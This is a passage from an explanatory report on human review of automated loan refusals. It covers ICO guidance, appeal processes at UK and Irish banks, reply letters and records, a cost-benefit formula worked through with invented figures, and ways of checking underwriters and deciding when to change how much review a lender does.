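Having the underwriter decide before she sees the score is meant to limit automation bias, but it could also cause mistakes. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers gave too little weight to good advice, and an underwriter who has already committed to an answer might be even less willing to change it. The lender can test this by showing the score first on a random half of files and comparing the mistakes in the two halves. It cannot hide the score altogether, because the ICO expects reviewers to have all the relevant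 data that the system used.

Reviewers also need to know how far to trust the model. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) summarises earlier ICO advice to train reviewers in "a healthy level of scepticism" and tell them how often the system could be wrong. An overall error rate is little help with a particular file, so the lender gives underwriters a rate for each reason for referral. This tells them that mistakes are more than twice as common in contradictory files as in borderline ones.

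The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the firm is deciding, from human intervention, which the applicant requests afterwards. An automatic referral to an underwriter is involvement. If the underwriter upholds the refusal, the applicant can still ask for a review under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, and one of the underwriter's colleagues should carry it out. Santander tells business customers that someone who took no part in the original decision will handle their appeal. Griggs told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) that at the UK banks in the appeals process, this person was usually a more senior lender.

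### New evidence

Griggs also told the committee that the second lender asked for more information nine times out of ten, and that banks reversed 37% of the refusals that customers appealed. Several banks had tracked the loans they made after an appeal, and most found that these defaulted at the same rate as their ordinary loans. This is some of the best evidence that review on request can work, because the banks had originally refused all of these borrowers. But it concerns business loans, comes from the man who oversaw the process, and cannot show how many of the failed appeals should have succeeded.

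The lender accepts evidence that the data were wrong when the software made its decision, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else. It also accepts evidence of circumstances that the software did not collect data on or that have changed since, such as a pension letter or a new employment contract. TSB likewise considers both mistakes and changed circumstances.

TSB tells customers that they will need to supply supporting documents. This saves reviewers' time, but some applicants have a good argument and no documents to support it. For example, an applicant might point out that the system counted a car loan twice, which the underwriter can confirm from the file. Under the ICO's draft, people must be able to put forward their point of view, so a firm that ignored every request without documents would probably not meet this requirement. UK businesses could appeal for any reason, including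 that a refusal seemed unfair. The invented lender reviews all requests and asks for documents only if they could affect the result.

### Authority and time limits

An underwriter can approve a loan of up to €10,000 alone. Above that, a senior colleague must sign off on the decision to reverse or uphold the refusal, so that neither choice is easier. The underwriter may also offer a smaller loan, but EU law forbids approving a loan that the applicant is unlikely to repay.

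The lender judges underwriters on the quality of their reviews, which it measures with the checks described below. No underwriter loses a bonus because one approved borrower defaults. This follows the ICO's earlier advice that reviewers should be confident they will not suffer for overriding the system.

UK banks usually give customers 30 days to appeal. The ICO's draft mentions no deadline for the applicant, but the firm must act within one month and may take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several requests. TSB promises an answer within ten working days, while Bank of Scotland aims to settle 90% of business appeals within 30 days.

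A month is a long wait for an applicant who needs to fix a broken boiler, so the invented lender allows two working days to review automatic referrals and ten to review requests. Its request form asks whether the applicant needs the money by a particular date. The lender accepts requests for 90 days. After 30 days, it warns the applicant and then runs a new credit check, because the old data may no longer be accurate.

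### The reply and the record

In the ICO draft's loan example, an applicant needs to know which data the system processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The reply after a review should also include what the reviewer did. The couple might read that the software had recorded no income, that an underwriter had since read their severance agreement and pension letter, and that these showed enough money for the repayments.

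A second refusal is harder to explain than the first. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone after both a score and a human review must draw its reasons from both, according to *Model risk management has to cover the human in the loop* (2026), an article by the software vendor NETSOL Technologies that quotes the official commentary on Regulation B. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Drawing reasons from both stages and giving no more than four are good practice in other countries too. If the software refused a self-employed plumber for a short credit history and the underwriter upheld the refusal because his income had halved, a letter that mentioned only his credit history would lead him to fix the wrong problem.

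The letter should also tell him where to go next. Santander promises to suggest other sources of finance if an appeal fails. Ireland provides an outside reviewer for small businesses and farms, a service now established in law by the Credit Review Act 2026. The lender can reject the reviewer's recommendation but must explain why, according to Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste Simon Harris and Minister Robert Troy welcome the enactment*. The service had upheld 597 of the 1,014 appeals that reached a conclusion, according to an earlier count by the Government of Ireland. Some of the borrowers whose appeals were upheld got only a promise that the bank would reassess them if their business met certain targets. The figures cover people determined enough to seek an outside opinion, so they do not show that banks wrongly refuse most applicants.

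For each review, the lender's record contains:

- the data, the score and the version of the model
- the underwriter's provisional decision, and whether she changed it after seeing the score
- any new evidence, and whether she spoke to the applicant
- the final decision, a coded reason and a sentence of explanation
- the time she spent.

NETSOL argues that recording reasons during the review costs less than reconstructing them from emails a year later. The company sells software for this, but the argument is plausible. Coded reasons also make the records searchable. If "income starts within a year" appears on 60 reversals in a quarter, the lender should change its application form.

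### When a review pays for itself

The lender chose its 5,000 referrals partly by cost. In purely financial terms, a review is worth doing when

*p·r·v* > (1 − *p*)·*w·c* + *k*

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. Here *p* is the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, *r* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *v* is the value of a correction. The left side is therefore the average benefit of a review. On the right, *w* is the share of correct refusals that the reviewer reverses, *c* is the cost of each such mistake, and *k* is the cost of the review.

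The table compares a review of every refusal with a review of the 5,000 selected files. All the inputs are invented.

| | All 30,000 refusals | 5,000 selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that are wrong (*p*) | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong refusals corrected (*r*) | 40% | 60% |
| Value of a correction (*v*) | €600 | €600 |
| Correct refusals reversed (*w*) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of each wrong reversal (*c*) | €1,500 | €1,500 |
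| Cost of a review (*k*) | €25 | €25 |
| Gain from corrections | €720,000 | €540,000 |
| Loss from wrong reversals | €2,025,000 | €262,500 |
| Cost of reviews | €750,000 | €125,000 |
| **Result** | **−€2,055,000** | **+€152,500** |

Reviewing every refusal adds to wages, but the main problem is that underwriters make more mistakes than they correct. Of the 30,000 refusals, 27,000 are correct, so even a 5% error rate leads underwriters to approve 1,350 people they should have refused, while they correct 1,200 mistakes. In the selected files, they correct 900 mistakes and make 175. The assumed *r* is higher there because underwriters know where to look when a file comes with a note such as "no income, large balance".

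The lender would break even on reviewing every file if a correction were worth about €2,313, compared with €431 if it reviewed only the selected files. The next table also varies the other assumptions, with everything else kept as in the first table.

| Change | All refusals | Selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never reverse a correct refusal | −€30,000 | +€415,000 |
| Reviewers reverse 10% of correct refusals | −€4,080,000 | −€110,000 |
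| Reviewers correct 40% of wrong refusals in both groups | −€2,055,000 | −€27,500 |
| A review costs €50 | −€2,805,000 | +€27,500 |
| A correction is worth €420 | −€2,271,000 | −€9,500 |
| A correction is worth €4,000 | +€2,025,000 | +€3,212,500 |
| A correction is worth €4,000, and a wrong reversal costs €3,000 | €0 | +€2,950,000 |

The profit on the selected files is fragile. It disappears if reviewers reverse more than about 8% of correct refusals or correct fewer than 43% of wrong ones. The €600 value is also optimistic, because it is what the lender earns from a borrower who is certain to repay. If a default costs €5,400, as in the earlier example, an applicant with a 3% chance of default is worth only €420, and at that value the reviews lose a little money.

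The last two rows count the applicant's interests as well as the lender's. As in the earlier example, a refused applicant who had to borrow elsewhere at 19% instead of 8% would lose about €3,400. Adding that to the lender's own €600 makes a correction worth €4,000, and reviewing every refusal then seems well worthwhile. But a wrong reversal also harms the applicant, who gets a loan they cannot repay. If that harm doubles the cost of a wrong reversal to €3,000, reviewing every refusal exactly breaks even. The case for universal review therefore depends heavily on whose losses should count, which the formula cannot determine.

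The average for the selected files also conceals large differences between the reasons for referral.

| Reason for referral | Files | Refusals that are wrong | Result per file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cutoff | 2,600 | 20% | −€13 | −€33,800 |
| Missing or contradictory data | 2,000 | 45% | +€96 | +€191,500 |
| Possible vulnerability | 400 | 20% | −€13 | −€5,200 |

All the profit comes from reviewing the contradictory files. Reviewing borderline files, the kind that German banks send to a risk analyst, loses money. With more realistic values, a borrower with an 11% chance of default costs the lender only €60 on average, so a wrong reversal does little damage, but a document that lowers the estimate to 8% makes the loan worth only €120. The lender again loses €13 per file. It would do better to request payslips from borderline applicants through its website and keep underwriters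 for the contradictory files. It should also continue to review the files of vulnerable customers, since those reviews were never meant to make a profit.

### What the calculation leaves out

The lender can use the formula to decide which refusals to review unprompted, but not whether to grant an applicant's request for review. Suppose that reviewing a refused €300 loan costs €40 and that a correction earns €15. The lender would lose money on every requested review, but EU law would still require it to carry out the review. It can reduce the cost with a better form or clearer reasons, but it may not refuse a request because the review would be unprofitable.

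The formula also treats each review separately, so it leaves out the benefit to later applicants when a review leads the lender to correct its form. This is a reason to review some files even when the review costs more than the benefit the formula counts.

People who never ask for a review are harder to account for. Suppose that 3% of the other 25,000 applicants ask, that 40% of those 750 refusals are wrong, and that underwriters correct 80% of the wrong ones. The lender would then correct 240 mistakes on request and 900 through automatic referral. Of the 3,000 wrong refusals, 1,860 would still stand.

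At the Treasury's suggestion, Griggs had the banks examine refusals that nobody had appealed. He told the committee that "well below 5%" of those businesses could have appealed, and presented this as reassuring. But about 99,600 refusals went unchallenged in the year to March 2013. If only 2% of them deserved an appeal, some 2,000 businesses missed out, compared with about 1,200 successful appeals, estimated from the 37% success rate.

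The people who don't contest a decision may also have the most to lose. OR Manager (2025) reports that in American health insurance, minority patients were less likely to contest a denied claim but more likely to win if they did. They may challenge only the most obvious errors, or they may have trouble getting help. Either explanation would mean that some people with good cases never come forward. If refused borrowers behave in the same way, a lender that relies only on complaints to find its mistakes will mostly correct those that affect confident people, and it might conclude that the others had no grievance.

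### Checking the reviewers

The lender needs to replace the invented inputs with measurements, and most of them can come from checks on its reviewers.

**Planted test cases** measure *r* and *w*. The lender takes old applications for which the right answer later became known, changes the names, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, suggests a version of this called mystery shopping, in which the firm supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. Since reviewers are supposed to telephone applicants, somebody has to play the applicant when they call.

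If an underwriter corrects 30 of 50 planted wrong refusals, her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, which is above the break-even rate of 43%. Wrong reversals are rarer, so measuring them takes a larger sample. An underwriter who reverses five of 100 planted correct refusals might have a true rate anywhere from 2% to 11%, so even 100 cases are too few to show whether she is within the 8% limit. The lender should therefore combine the results of all its underwriters before it decides whether the reviews lose money.

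**Blind second reviews** use real files. A second underwriter reviews 250 of the referred refusals without knowing the first one's decisions, and a senior colleague settles any disagreements. Suppose each underwriter correctly identifies 45 wrong refusals, including 27 that both identify. The second found 60% of the mistakes that the first found, so if they work independently, she probably found about 60% of all the mistakes. The total is about 45 ÷ 0.6, or 75. Together they identified 63, so both missed about 12.

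The estimate is too low if both underwriters tend to miss the same things. For example, two people who learned the job from the same manager may both distrust income from seasonal work. Planted cases test for this better because the correct answer doesn't depend on a colleague's opinion.

**Random samples of unreviewed refusals** estimate *p* among the 25,000 people whose files no underwriter saw. Each year the lender picks 500 of them at random and telephones them. If 30 were wrongly refused, the rate is about 6%, which suggests between 1,000 and 2,000 mistakes in the whole group. The lender offers a new decision to anyone it finds was wrongly refused. The sample does not replace review on request. Under the ICO's draft, spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the process.

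**Override rates by group** can reveal unequal treatment, although a difference between two groups has more than one possible cause. Suppose underwriters reverse 24% of refusals for applicants under 40 and 12% for those over 60. They may be harsher to older people, or the model may make more mistakes about younger ones. The lender can tell these apart by planting pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's age. If underwriters approve the younger applicant in 18 pairs and the older one in four, age is affecting their decisions. To compare groups on real files, the lender has to know who belongs to each, and application forms usually don't record ethnicity, though they all record age.

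The ICO's toolkit also recommends a manageable caseload and a way to re-examine decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. At half an hour per file, 5,000 referrals take 2,500 hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. The lender employs three underwriters, which leaves time for requests, test cases and second reviews. If one underwriter fails the tests, the other two recheck that underwriter's recent files, including upheld refusals, and the lender contacts anyone who was wrongly refused.

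### When to change the amount of review

The Financial Stability Board suggests performance measures and requests from users as possible triggers for changing the form of oversight. Choosing the triggers in advance makes it harder for a manager to cut reviews to save money. The invented lender uses these triggers, with several of the thresholds taken from the break-even points above.

| Measure | Trigger | Response |
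|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among unreviewed files | Above 8% | Look for a common cause and add a referral rule |
| Wrong refusals among unreviewed files | Below 3% for two years | Halve the random sample |
| Wrong refusals among files referred for one reason | Below 23% for a year | Replace the review with an automatic request for documents, except for vulnerable customers |
| Planted wrong refusals that underwriters correct | Below 43% | Reduce caseloads and retrain |
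| Planted correct refusals that underwriters reverse | Above 8% | Retrain, and re-examine recent reversals |
| Refusals reversed on request | Above 40% | Test the model for faults |

The last trigger follows the ICO's warning, in its draft, that frequent reversals after a challenge may indicate a problem with the system. The design deliberately omits an opposite trigger for a low reversal rate, because a low rate does not prove that the model is accurate, and applicants keep the right to ask for human review whatever the rate.

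Small samples could set off these triggers by chance. The lender measures the error rate among unreviewed files once a year, because a quarterly sample of 125 could show anything from 2% to 10% when the true rate is 6%. For the first three months after the lender installs a new model or starts buying data from a different credit bureau, underwriters also check a random tenth of refusals before the letters go out. By the formula, these extra reviews, about 625 in all, will probably lose money, but a fault in a new model could otherwise affect thousands of applicants before anyone noticed.

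The ICO's toolkit also suggests that firms be able to switch to manual processing if the system fails. Three underwriters could not do this for long, because reviewing all 2,500 refusals in a month would take 1,250 hours, the work of about nine people. The lender therefore plans to stop sending refusals, tell applicants that their decisions will be late, and let the underwriters start with those who need the money soonest.
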